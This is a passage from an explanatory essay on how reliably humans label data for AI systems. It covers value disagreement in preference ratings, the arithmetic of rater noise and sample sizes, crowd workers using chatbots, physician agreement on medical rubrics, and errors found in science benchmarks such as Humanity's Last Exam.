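Participants disagreed even when they asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists, and their ratings differed. The models' ranking also depended on who rated them. One model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and another gained seven in Africa. In the sample chosen to represent the United States, the most popular model won only 45% of the time when people saw it alongside three others.

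These results don't cleanly separate values from mistakes. A slider is hard to use consistently, and random samples of 100 participants produced noticeably different rankings, so some of the regional shifts could be chance. A better test is to ask the same person several related questions, because a value should affect many of their answers, whereas a mistake on one question does little to predict the next answer.

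Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, came closer to this. They surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person answered 20 everyday prompts by choosing among four replies, typically two that reflected opposite values, a balanced one and a model's default. To someone struggling with a loss, one reply might offer the support of their faith and another might say only that healing takes time. They averaged each person's choices into two scores, one from 0 (traditional) to 1 (secular) and one for whether the person put security or self-expression first. Most people scored near the middle, but every country had many people with each combination of high and low scores, so values varied widely within countries.

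Some of that spread is still noise. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two scales, each score averages only about seven choices. With so few choices, a quarter of people would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 even if everyone picked at random among the three hand-chosen replies.

The 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied far less than the people did. Nearly all the models' English answers were secular and favored self-expression, but only 41% of people's scores fell in that range. When a model wrote four replies to a prompt independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a reply that expressed traditional values. When no reply did, a person who would have preferred one had to pick something else, so the preference label recorded a preference they didn't have. Asking the model to write four replies with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional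 reply to 60%.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. These explanations can show whether someone wanted something different or just misread the reply.

Averaging reduces error because mistakes in different directions cancel out, but it doesn't resolve differences in values. Suppose 60% of people prefer the secular reply to the grieving person, 40% prefer the religious one, and nobody is mistaken. A majority of five people picks the secular reply 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it 98% of the time. The more people the developer asks, the more certain the label looks and the less it reflects the other 40%. Averages can also hide worse results for particular groups. In PRISM's American sample,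 letting 100 white participants choose the model gave slightly better results for the population as a whole than letting 100 representative participants choose, but non-white participants were worse off.

### The arithmetic of noise

When disagreement does come from mistakes, a developer can calculate how accurate the raters are without knowing the answers. Assume that every question has two possible answers, one of them right, that each rater finds it with probability $q$, and that raters make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is

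$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}.$$

Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other about 72% of the time. That rate gives $q = (1 + \sqrt{0.44})/2$, or about 0.83, which means each rater is right roughly five times in six.

If both answers are equally likely beforehand, such a label carries $1 - H(q)$ bits, where $H$ is the earlier formula for the information in an uncertain answer. When $q = 0.83$, this is about 0.35 bits. Matching the information in a 15-trillion-token corpus would take more than 120 trillion labels, rather than 43 trillion.

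Asking several people restores the accuracy. A majority of five is right if at least three of them are, which has the probability

$$q^5 + 5q^4(1-q) + 10q^3(1-q)^2 \approx 0.96.$$

| Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of one rater | Bits per label | Accuracy of a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.15 | 87% |
| 72% | 83% | 0.35 | 96% |
| 80% | 89% | 0.49 | 99% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.70 | 99.9% |

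Five labels on one pair cost five times as much as one label, though, and a majority verdict that is right 96% of the time provides only about 0.77 bits of information. Single labels on five different pairs provide about 1.7 bits in total. Training a reward model averages over many pairs anyway, so it is often better to label new pairs than to label the same pair again. Repeated labels make more sense for a test set, where each answer has to be right.

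### When the assumptions fail

An agreement rate of 72% fits other explanations equally well. Suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on every question 83% of people prefer one answer and 17% prefer the other. Two people would again agree 72% of the time. A majority of five would identify the larger group's preference 96% of the time, and the answers the calculation counted as errors would be the smaller group's opinions.

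Or suppose there is always a right answer, but questions differ in difficulty. On 44% of them everyone is right, and on the other 56% everyone guesses. Agreement is 44% plus half of 56%, which is 72% again. But the majority vote of five guessers is still a guess, so the majority is right only 72% of the time instead of 96%. A developer can detect this by having ten or more people label a sample of questions and looking at how the votes split. Votes on the difficult questions would cluster around an even split.

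Shared mistakes, which can also distort forum votes, are harder to detect because they produce agreement. For example, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd workers' and experts' ratings of how much empathy messages expressed. Agreement between the two groups was low, with a median kappa of 0.33, even with partial credit for near misses. The crowd workers also gave higher ratings, possibly because they judged what the writer seemed to intend rather than what the message expressed. Averaging more crowd ratings would estimate the crowd's view more precisely without bringing it closer to the experts' view. If the experts are right, fixing this would require labels from people with their training.

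### How many judgments a small difference takes

Many questions about preferences concern small differences, for example whether people prefer a new version of a model to the old one. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many judgments it takes to answer them. If people prefer the new version with probability $0.5 + d$, the number of judgments needed is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 1.28)^2}{4d^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{d^2}.$$

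The two constants in the numerator come from the standard choices of a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference and a 90% chance of detecting a difference of size $d$.

| Share preferring the new version | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 55% | about 1,050 |
| 51% | about 26,300 |

Halving the margin between two models quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it. Lee examined 34 pairs of models that had each received at least 200 clear verdicts on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. In six of the pairs, the winner got 60% of the verdicts or less, and a typical one of these needed about 500 judgments, more than such comparisons usually get. Lee concludes that when a test finds no difference, the reason is often that too few people took part, so the result doesn't show that the models are equally good.

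Searching first for the most informative prompts saves human judgments only when a few types of prompt account for most of the difference, which was rare in the data. Lee proves that when all types are about equally informative, no such strategy does substantially better in the worst case than sampling each type in proportion to how common it is. Choosing the prompts carefully in advance helps more. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of test prompts, preferences varied about a third less from prompt to prompt than on Chatbot Arena, but the result applies to a narrower range of uses.

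The formula assumes independent judgments, and even slight dependence can make a small difference impossible to detect. If every two judgments have a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ of them give as much information as $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.001, a million judgments are equivalent to just under 1,000 independent ones, fewer than it takes to detect a 55% preference. Lee found almost no correlation among judgments of the same prompt on Chatbot Arena, so dependence was not the problem there.

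The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn about differences in values. Zhang and colleagues' dataset has ten people per prompt, which is enough to show that people disagree across many prompts. On any single prompt, though, ten people can reliably reveal a preference only if about 95% of people share it. Detecting a 56% preference on one question in each of the five countries would take about 3,650 answers.

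### Paid raters who ask a language model

It has become harder to assume that raters judge independently now that they can use chatbots. When a rater copies a chatbot's answer, the buyer pays human rates for a language model's judgment. If several raters do this, their labels share the model's mistakes.

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) has some of the newest figures on suspected AI use in paid online surveys. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and privacy on two websites where people do small paid tasks, and recorded what participants copied, pasted and typed. They suspected participants of using AI if they copied the survey's text and pasted in a longer text from elsewhere, pasted something into every open question, or admitted to using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a site aimed at academic researchers, and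 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The earlier studies they review mostly put the share between 20% and 46%.

Suppose the flagged participants had let the same model decide their verdicts. They would be the majority on 97% of five-person panels at Mechanical Turk's rate, compared with 0.5% at Prolific's. Raters would agree more as more of them used AI, so a developer who used agreement to check quality would think quality had improved.

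Xu and Malkin can't show from their data that this happens with multiple-choice verdicts. They measured open-ended answers, had about 50 participants per group and couldn't confirm who had used a model. Suspected users also did worse on a simple reading question that current chatbots answer easily (67.4% correct, compared with 90.9%), so they may have used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest without much thought. Their opinions differed from other participants' on six of nine multiple-choice questions. For example, they were more comfortable with drones capturing images of them in private spaces such as bedrooms. Those answers are poor evidence of what people value, whether they came from a model or from careless clicking.

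Countermeasures had mixed results. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked to avoid AI showed signs of using it, although a drop from 8% to zero in groups this small could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, where they disabled copying and pasting, at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Screening for speed wouldn't have helped, since suspected AI users took no less time than the others.

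These figures affect the older moral datasets less than new ones. Mechanical Turk workers gave the Norm Bank's judgments before ChatGPT existed. Someone who repeated the project there today could easily collect many judgments generated by language models.

Researchers often miss the problem or tolerate it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers, including 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 said they had noticed answers written by a model, and about one in seven of the 44 kept those answers and treated them like any others. The other 56 may have had honest workers or may not have checked.

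Better-known employers have the same problem. OpenAI has thousands of contractors who help improve its models, and *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several of them had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. The firings show that someone was checking, but not how many cases the checks missed. Checking would also become more expensive as a collection grows. If 8% of the raters behind 30 billion labels used a model, as many as 2.4 billion labels would have been influenced by it.

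## Medicine: how reliably physicians judge answers

A physician judging a medical answer can look up facts such as a drug's dose or the normal range of a blood test. They also have to notice what the answer leaves out and decide how much it matters, because every sentence can be correct while the answer omits a symptom that should send the patient to a hospital. And they have to judge the patient's risk from a few lines of text, without being able to examine or question the patient.

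### One reply, two groups of physicians

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese test of medical language models, describes a patient with long-standing diabetes and a blood pressure of 160/98 who reports worsening dizziness, palpitations, numb limbs, a near-faint, and chest tightness and breathlessness on exertion. Claude Opus 4.6 replied with a plausible overview that pointed to high blood pressure, possible nerve damage from diabetes and warning signs of heart trouble. Two groups of physicians checked the reply against the same list of yes-or-no criteria. Their agreement score implies that they disagreed on at least about two-thirds of the criteria. On another model's reply to the same patient, they agreed almost completely.

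Many of the disputed criteria required specific guidance, such as asking which medicines the patient takes, warning them not to change doses on their own, and saying which symptoms need emergency care. The reply covered these points only generally or implicitly, and the physicians disagreed about whether that was enough.

Two competent physicians could score this reply differently for other reasons. A cardiologist might see a possible heart attack and reject any reply that doesn't begin with advice to go to an emergency department. A diabetes specialist might first suspect low blood sugar, which also causes dizziness and palpitations, and look for advice to check the patient's blood sugar.

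How physicians judge an answer also depends on their country. The physicians who wrote the criteria for ClinConsensus could draw on a list of 73 general criteria. One of these puts Chinese guidelines first, then East Asian ones, then broader ones, and another rules out drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved. A physician in Germany might give full marks to a reply that fails both.

Other criteria on the list conflict with each other. A reply should recommend medical care urgently enough, but it shouldn't be alarmist about minor symptoms or add to a patient's anxiety. How a physician balances these depends on how much risk they will accept for a patient they can't see.

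### How often physicians agree

HealthBench, the rubric-based test mentioned earlier, has data on how often physicians disagree. OpenAI released it in 2025 with 5,000 conversations and a median of 11 criteria for each. A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so a reply can lose points for dangerous content as well as gain them for useful content. HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor by Hicks and colleagues, uses real clinicians' chats.

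To check HealthBench's scoring, OpenAI had physicians decide whether replies met 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts, from 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion. Nearly every pair was judged by exactly two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. They judged the criteria met 77% of the time, so they would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.37.

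Newer collections often report a different statistic, macro-F1. Suppose two raters both say "met" $B$ times and disagree $D$ times. The F1 for "met" is then

$$F1 = \frac{2B}{2B + D}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the corresponding one for "not met". If both raters say "met" equally often, it has a simple relation to kappa:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1 + \kappa}{2}.$$

A macro-F1 of 0.5 is therefore chance level, so a score that looks high may reflect only modest agreement beyond chance. The two physicians in the earlier example, who agreed on 80 of 100 answers, had a macro-F1 of 0.69 and a kappa of 0.375.

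Zheng and colleagues had two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, judge 11 models' replies to 250 cases, using 30 criteria per case. Each group gave 82,500 verdicts. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54. The groups accepted similar shares of the criteria overall (51.0% and 54.3%), so a difference in strictness was not the main cause of their disagreement. Some of it may reflect experience, because 80 of the 90 physicians in the first group were residents, who are still in specialist training, while the second group had none.

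Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the replies, from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2. Macro-F1 was below 0.6 on more than 28% of Kimi's cases and about 6% of DeepSeek's. Zheng and colleagues attribute many of the low scores to replies that were broadly plausible but left important points implicit. GPT-5.2, the model with the best test results, had the second-highest agreement, so better replies weren't necessarily harder to judge.

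Physicians agreed more in Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Fourteen clinicians built the benchmark, Med Evidence Bench: two advisors defined its scope, seven specialists wrote the criteria, three verifiers checked the evidence behind them, and two reviewers settled disputes. It has 1,536 items and 6,411 criteria. Three senior physicians who hadn't helped write the criteria then judged one model's replies to 159 items on a total of 1,296 criteria. The average kappa was 0.81.

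That figure is not directly comparable with the others. Zhao and colleagues compared each physician with the shared verdict of the other two, and when those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided. A physician usually agrees more with a settled verdict than with one colleague. All the replies also came from a single model.

*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher agreement among licensed physicians who checked replies against detailed criteria. By contrast, the survey in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used no criteria lists. Its 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to real questions from doctors in their own specialty and rated which answer was better on accuracy, usefulness, sources, completeness and ease of verification.

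| Collection | Who judged | What they judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 186 physicians | 29,511 combinations of a reply and a general criterion | About 0.37 |
| ClinConsensus | Groups of 90 and 45 physicians | 82,500 criteria, mostly written for the case | About 0.54 |
| Med Evidence Bench | 3 senior physicians | 1,296 criteria written for the case | 0.81 |
| ProMedical-Bench | Licensed physicians | 795 samples with detailed criteria | 0.88 (weighted) |
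| Real-POCQi (Feng's survey) | 149 matched specialists | 1,156 comparisons of two answers | 0.23 to 0.38, but 0.09 for ease of verification (weighted) |

Weighted kappas give partial credit for near misses. Feng and colleagues describe most of their weighted kappas as moderate to high, though a kappa usually has to reach 0.6 to count as substantial agreement. Physicians' ratings in the survey were within one point of each other on a five-point scale about 75% of the time, but two people answering at random would be that close 52% of the time.

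Physicians in these collections tend to agree more when the criteria are more specific. The collections also differ in their replies, physicians and statistics, so specific criteria may not fully explain the pattern.

Low agreement makes the results of small panels hard to trust. Feng and colleagues found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence, a specialized medical tool, to three general-purpose models. Vishwanath and colleagues had found the opposite with 12 physicians from one institution, who scored each answer separately. The two studies used different questions, methods and physicians, and it isn't yet known which difference caused the opposite results. OpenEvidence collected the data for Feng's study, though the raters didn't know which system had written each answer.

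### Facts, completeness and tone

Physicians agree most when an answer contains something definite to check. Zhao and colleagues sorted their criteria by reasoning step, from finding abnormal results in a laboratory report to recommending what to do about them.

| What the criterion checks | Physicians' average kappa |
|---|---|
| Calculations, such as a clinical score based on blood results | 0.92 |
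| Absence of listed dangerous errors | 0.86 |
| Identifying the relevant findings | 0.75 |
| Naming the evidence that applies | 0.74 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.62 |
| Recommending the next step | 0.62 |

The bottom two rows are about what to conclude and do for a particular patient, which is usually what the patient wants to know.

Other studies show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated prescriptions and advice from AI models and doctors. The reliability of their average rating was 0.94 for the Western diagnosis and 0.75 for instructions on taking the medicine. Averaging five ratings hides much of the noise in each. If the average of $k$ ratings has reliability $R$, a single rating has

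$$R_1 = \frac{R}{k - (k-1)R},$$

which gives about 0.76 for the diagnosis and 0.37 for the instructions. Similarly, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports an average kappa of 0.61 for whether answers were correct, but only 0.21 on a similar measure for how difficult the questions were.

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, combined 9,217 scores from several studies, given by 11 physicians. The physicians agreed 92% of the time when scoring how close a list of possible diagnoses came to the known answer in published cases, and 67% of the time when scoring diagnostic reasoning on a 19-point scale. The 92% figure is easier to reach because it counts scores within one point of each other, on a scale from 0 to 5, as agreement.

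The evidence on completeness is less clear. In Feng's survey, agreement on completeness fell in the same low range as agreement on accuracy, so specialists can disagree even about facts when the question is as broad as "Which response is more factually accurate?" Length also affected both ratings. All four systems won more accuracy comparisons than they lost when their answer was longer. A shared preference for long answers would raise physicians' agreement while making their labels worse.

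None of these collections isolates tone well. The closest measure is HealthBench's hedging criteria, which cover how a reply expresses uncertainty. Physicians disagreed on 19.2% of these cases, the lowest rate of the seven groups. They disagreed most on whether a reply should have asked for more information (30.0%) and on emergency referrals (25.8%). These figures don't support the view that physicians agree on substance and disagree on manner.

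### Disagreement as a ceiling

Physician disagreement limits how well any judge can score when physicians' verdicts serve as the correct answers. When two physicians agree, a model judge can match both, but when they disagree, it can match only one. Physicians in HealthBench disagreed 22.5% of the time, so a model's highest possible agreement with individual verdicts is 77.5% plus half of 22.5%, or about 89%. A model with better medical judgment than any of the physicians couldn't score higher and might score lower.

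Physicians also disagree in ordinary clinical work, where they have real patients or tissue samples in front of them. Borgohain and Mariathas cite several examples:

- Pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed on 75.3% of diagnoses overall, and on 48% of borderline cases with abnormal cells.
- In trials of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, the kappa for major depression was 0.28.
- Radiologists disagree on about 30% to 40% of cases in clinical trials, across specialties.

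By this standard, the disagreement in HealthBench isn't a sign of careless labeling.

Differences in how strict physicians are explain little of their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician giving the verdict accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion being applied for 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular case or from chance. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so dismissing a few raters wouldn't solve the problem.

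Some of the remaining variation may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently. When pathologists looked at the same borderline breast biopsy twice, they gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so the size of this effect there is unknown. Most cases also have only two verdicts, which is too few to show whether a disagreement comes from one physician's mistake or from a broader difference of opinion among physicians.

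### What the remedies cost, and what they improve

Adjudication means having another physician decide when the first two disagree. At HealthBench's disagreement rate, this would take about 2.2 verdicts per case instead of one. If the disagreements came from independent mistakes, the earlier formula for rater accuracy suggests that adjudication would raise the share of correct labels from about 87% to 95%. If the physicians disagree because one accepts more risk than the other, a third vote settles the label but doesn't make it more correct. Adjudication also can't fix a mistake that the first two share, because nobody reviews the cases on which they agree. Adjudicators help more when they check the sources instead of only casting another vote.

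Physicians can judge a reply against many narrow criteria instead of one broad question, such as whether it is complete, but writing the criteria takes a lot of time. According to Zheng and colleagues, physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case with its 30 criteria, and another 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. The average was about 14 hours or more per case, over 40 times the 20 minutes assumed earlier for one expert verdict. The reported cost of about 1.6 million yuan works out to little more than 40 yuan an hour, so the reported hours may be too high or the reported cost too low. Once the criteria are written, physicians can apply them to any number of replies.

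Narrow criteria seem to raise agreement, but they can be poor measures of a good answer. When physicians from leading Chinese hospitals answered 285 of the cases themselves, their replies met an average of only 10.2 of the 30 criteria. The physicians may have written too briefly, or the criteria may include many things a good physician wouldn't say. Each criterion also counts equally, so omitting a disclaimer lowers the score as much as omitting an instruction to call an ambulance.

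In a study by Buckley and colleagues, physicians agreed in 95% of cases when scoring decisions about how to manage patients, the highest rate of the five tasks compared. But when GPT-5 saw only the first 50 tokens of the case descriptions, it still earned at least 80% of the points on four out of five questions, as graded by a model trained to imitate the physicians' scoring. The researchers suggest that the questions revealed important details and that the criteria may reward good guesses. Physicians can therefore agree closely on scores that are weak evidence of whether a model has understood the patient.

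Experts could save time by checking criteria that language models have written. In a small audit in *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), two medical experts rated such criteria for 17 questions without knowing their source. When three models had independently proposed the criteria and another model had reviewed them, each expert judged 99.3% of the 136 criteria relevant. When a single model had written the criteria, the experts judged 86.8% and 86.0% relevant.

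The experts' percentages were similar, but they may have disagreed about individual criteria. In the single-model set, one expert rejected 18 criteria and the other rejected 19. If they rejected entirely different criteria, they agreed on only 73% of the set. The audit tested only whether the listed criteria were relevant, not whether important ones were missing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring support from all three models can exclude useful criteria that only one or two proposed.

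**Links to evidence** address the objection in *GAPS* (2025) that HealthBench's criteria have no formal connection to medical evidence and that physicians weighted them without a clear rationale. In Med Evidence Bench, every criterion that makes a medical claim points to a specific passage in a collection of about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and other documents. Physicians checked whether the passage applied to the patient and, if it didn't, revised the criterion until it did. This is slow, but it can improve validity as well as agreement, because anyone can check a criterion's source and, when a guideline changes, find the criteria to update.

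Links to guidelines don't establish which guideline is right, though. Most of the documents are Chinese, and a reply based on equivalent international advice might not receive credit. The criteria for naming evidence also require a source, so a reply with the correct conclusion could lose points for not citing one. Physicians still disagreed most about how to apply evidence to a patient, which citations can't resolve.

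Matching physicians to questions in their specialty should make their judgments more valid, because a cardiologist is more likely to notice a mistake about heart drugs. Judging can be quick. Feng's specialists spent a median of 127 seconds on each comparison. Finding them was harder, as only 149 of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey. At that rate, emailing a million physicians would produce roughly 100,000 comparisons, far fewer than the 300 million expert labels in the earlier low estimate.

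Matching physicians to their own field didn't produce high agreement in Feng's survey, but the survey had no unmatched group for comparison. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians disagreed less when judging cases in their own field, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged, so they could easily have missed an effect.

**Adding missing information** to a question takes less effort than any of these. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases on HealthBench questions that were ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% on questions with no uncertainty and 13.4% on questions where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself. However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Real patients also leave things out, so a test with only complete questions would increase agreement by avoiding one of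 the hardest parts of answering them.

### Could patient outcomes replace opinion?

A developer could, in principle, record what happened to patients instead of relying on physicians' opinions. Zhao and colleagues say that only prospective studies, which follow patients from the start, can show whether a model is safe and benefits them.

Such studies are slow because serious harm is rare and the effect of one piece of advice is usually small. Suppose 2.0% of patients come to serious harm after one kind of advice and 1.8% after another. Under the same conventions as for the preference tests earlier, the number of patients needed in each group is about

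$$n \approx \frac{10.5 \times [0.020 \times 0.980 + 0.018 \times 0.982]}{(0.020 - 0.018)^2} \approx 98{,}000.$$

A trial of almost 200,000 people would then support only one verdict on one kind of advice. If the harm takes years to appear, as with badly controlled blood pressure, developers will have replaced the model long before the result is known.

Existing medical records would be faster to use, but they are confounded: patients who received different advice also differed in other ways. Suppose a chatbot sends 1,000 people with chest pain to the hospital and tells another 1,000 to rest. Within a month, 50 people in the first group and one in the second die. A program that labeled advice by outcome would mark "rest" as better, although the chatbot had correctly sent the sicker people to the hospital. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as age and blood pressure, but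 not for unrecorded ones. Assigning the advice at random would solve this, but no ethics committee would let researchers tell people with possible heart attacks to stay at home.

Outcomes are most useful as labels when a later test settles a question of fact, such as whether a patient had cancer. They can't show what the patient should have wanted. For example, if one treatment adds three months of life and another spares the patient constant nausea, someone still has to judge which result was better, even with complete records of both.

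## Physics and other research: judging work that few people can check

The reliability of physicists' labels depends mostly on what they have to judge. Many questions in physics have a single right answer, whatever anyone would prefer, which is a reason to expect more reliable labels from physicists than from physicians. The easiest task is to check an answer that somebody already knows. An argument for a new result is harder to judge because there is no known answer to compare it with. Deciding whether a research direction deserves years of work is harder still, since most of the relevant evidence doesn't exist yet. Fewer people are qualified for the harder tasks, and the available figures suggest that they also agree less.

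### Questions with a known answer

Rein and colleagues published GPQA, the biology, physics and chemistry test mentioned earlier, in 2023. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions so that people outside the field couldn't find the answers by searching the web. Other specialists in the same field and highly skilled people from other fields then tried to answer them.

The specialists, who had a PhD or were working toward one, got 65% right, according to a summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Their score rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognized in retrospect. The non-specialists got 34% right, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use the web freely.

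Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Someone who knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest would score

$$0.25 + 0.75k.$$

The non-specialists scored as if they knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest, and the specialists as if they knew 53%, so half an hour of searching was a poor substitute for training. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four options, 0.53 is also the kappa between the specialist who wrote a question and the one who answered it. Specialists would probably agree more often when labeling, because judging a worked solution is easier than solving the problem.

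The best-known version of the test, GPQA Diamond, contains only the 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most non-specialists got wrong. Selecting questions on which the specialists agreed makes the reference answers more trustworthy, but it also means researchers can't use the set to estimate how often specialists would agree on new questions.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder and broader test of 2,500 questions, about 9% of them in physics. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), describes a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Most accepted questions earned no money, but everyone who had a question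 accepted could become a co-author.

Contributors could submit a question only if leading language models failed to answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which reviewers with graduate degrees then refined and narrowed down. The filter made the test difficult, but it also favored questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. If each attempt was a separate question and 3% had wrong reference answers, there would be 2,100 flawed questions. If all of them passed the filter, they would make up 16% of the 13,000.

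Later checks found a problem of at least that size. FutureHouse, which builds AI for science, used people and AI to review the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

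Phan and colleagues put expert disagreement at 15.4% for the whole test and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. If a single dissenting reviewer counts as disagreement, the figure rises to 25%. Much of the gap between audits may therefore come from different ways of combining reviewers' opinions.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists checked each question, answer and explanation, several models tried the question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as released and corrected another 1,143, some of which had only a faulty explanation or bad notation. They couldn't settle the remaining 689.

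One correction concerned excitons, which are pairs made up of an electron and the gap it has left behind in a material. The original solution had confused several kinds of energy and arrived at a negative value for a quantity that has to be positive. The corrected value is 0.5 electronvolts. In a flat material, the energy holding the pair together at level $n$ is

$$E_n = \frac{0.5}{(n - 1/2)^2},$$

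which gives 2 electronvolts at the first level and 0.08 at the third, as in the corrected solution. A physicist can find an error like this with a few lines of algebra.

Zhai and colleagues couldn't reach such a clear verdict on many other physics questions. Among the questions that failed the first check, they judged 59.6% of the mathematics answers right and 36.8% wrong, leaving less than 4% undecided. In physics, they judged fewer than 30% right and left roughly two-thirds or more undecided. They typically left a question undecided because it relied on unstated assumptions, ambiguous notation or conventions that not everybody shares. Some questions may also have needed specialists the team didn't have.

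Models did far better on the corrected questions after the team fixed their text or answers, with GPT-5.2's score rising from 14% to 52%. This suggests that many of its apparent mistakes were errors in the test. But the method accounts for part of the gain, because the team chose which questions to examine partly by looking for strong disagreement between the models and the reference answer, and models suggested some of the corrections.

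### Arguments for a new result

Research questions have no known answer to check against, so a physicist has to judge the argument itself. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of judgment in one small field, high-temperature superconductivity. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance. In 1986, physicists discovered copper-oxide materials that do so at unusually high temperatures, and they still don't agree on why.

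Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions about the field, and the team collected answers from six AI systems in December 2024. Nine specialists graded the answers without knowing which system wrote each one. They gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four qualities: whether the answer presented competing views fairly, covered the known experiments, was concise, and cited good evidence. Grading every answer once would require 67 × 6 × 4 = 1,608 scores. Each specialist covered only some of the questions.

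All six systems did satisfactorily on questions whose answer was a definite number, such as the composition at which one material's electronic structure changes. They did worse on questions like what evidence supports a "quantum critical point", a change between two states of matter at absolute zero. The specialists expected ten lines of evidence, and even the best answers covered only a few. The systems missed relevant papers that didn't use the term, although two systems had those papers in their database.

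Another answer cited early evidence about how electrons pair up in some of the materials but didn't mention later work that revised the conclusion. A non-specialist who checked the citation would have found a real paper that supported the claim. Only someone who knew the field's history would have noticed the omission.

The two systems that drew on 1,726 experimental papers from a collection built on specialists' recommendations did best overall. The stronger was NotebookLM, a Google product, and several of the researchers worked at Google. Blind grading guards against favoritism, but the researchers had told NotebookLM to summarize the major competing views, and answers earned points for doing so. Some of its lead may come from that instruction.

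The published results are averages over questions and specialists. Readers can use them to compare the six systems, but not to tell how often two specialists would give the same answer the same grade. The specialists seem likely to disagree about fairness, because they held different views about which ideas in the field matter most.

Guo and colleagues say that few people in the world could answer questions at this level, and that their method doesn't scale to other fields or even to newer models. When their paper appeared in November 2025, the systems they had graded were about a year old. Training on such labels would be even harder, because experts would have to keep grading new answers.

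Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, put the physicists' work at the beginning instead. More than 50 physicists at 30 institutions wrote 71 unpublished research problems, each about as hard as a warm-up project for a new graduate student. They designed every problem so that a program could check the final answer:

1. A physicist wrote a problem from their own research, with a solution that was often more detailed than one in a journal.
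2. The author and the project's coordinators revised it, usually in three or more rounds and sometimes in as many as ten.
3. Researchers from closely related areas reviewed the problem, and other physicists checked the derivation.
4. The physicists specified which forms of the answer were equivalent and how far a number could be off.

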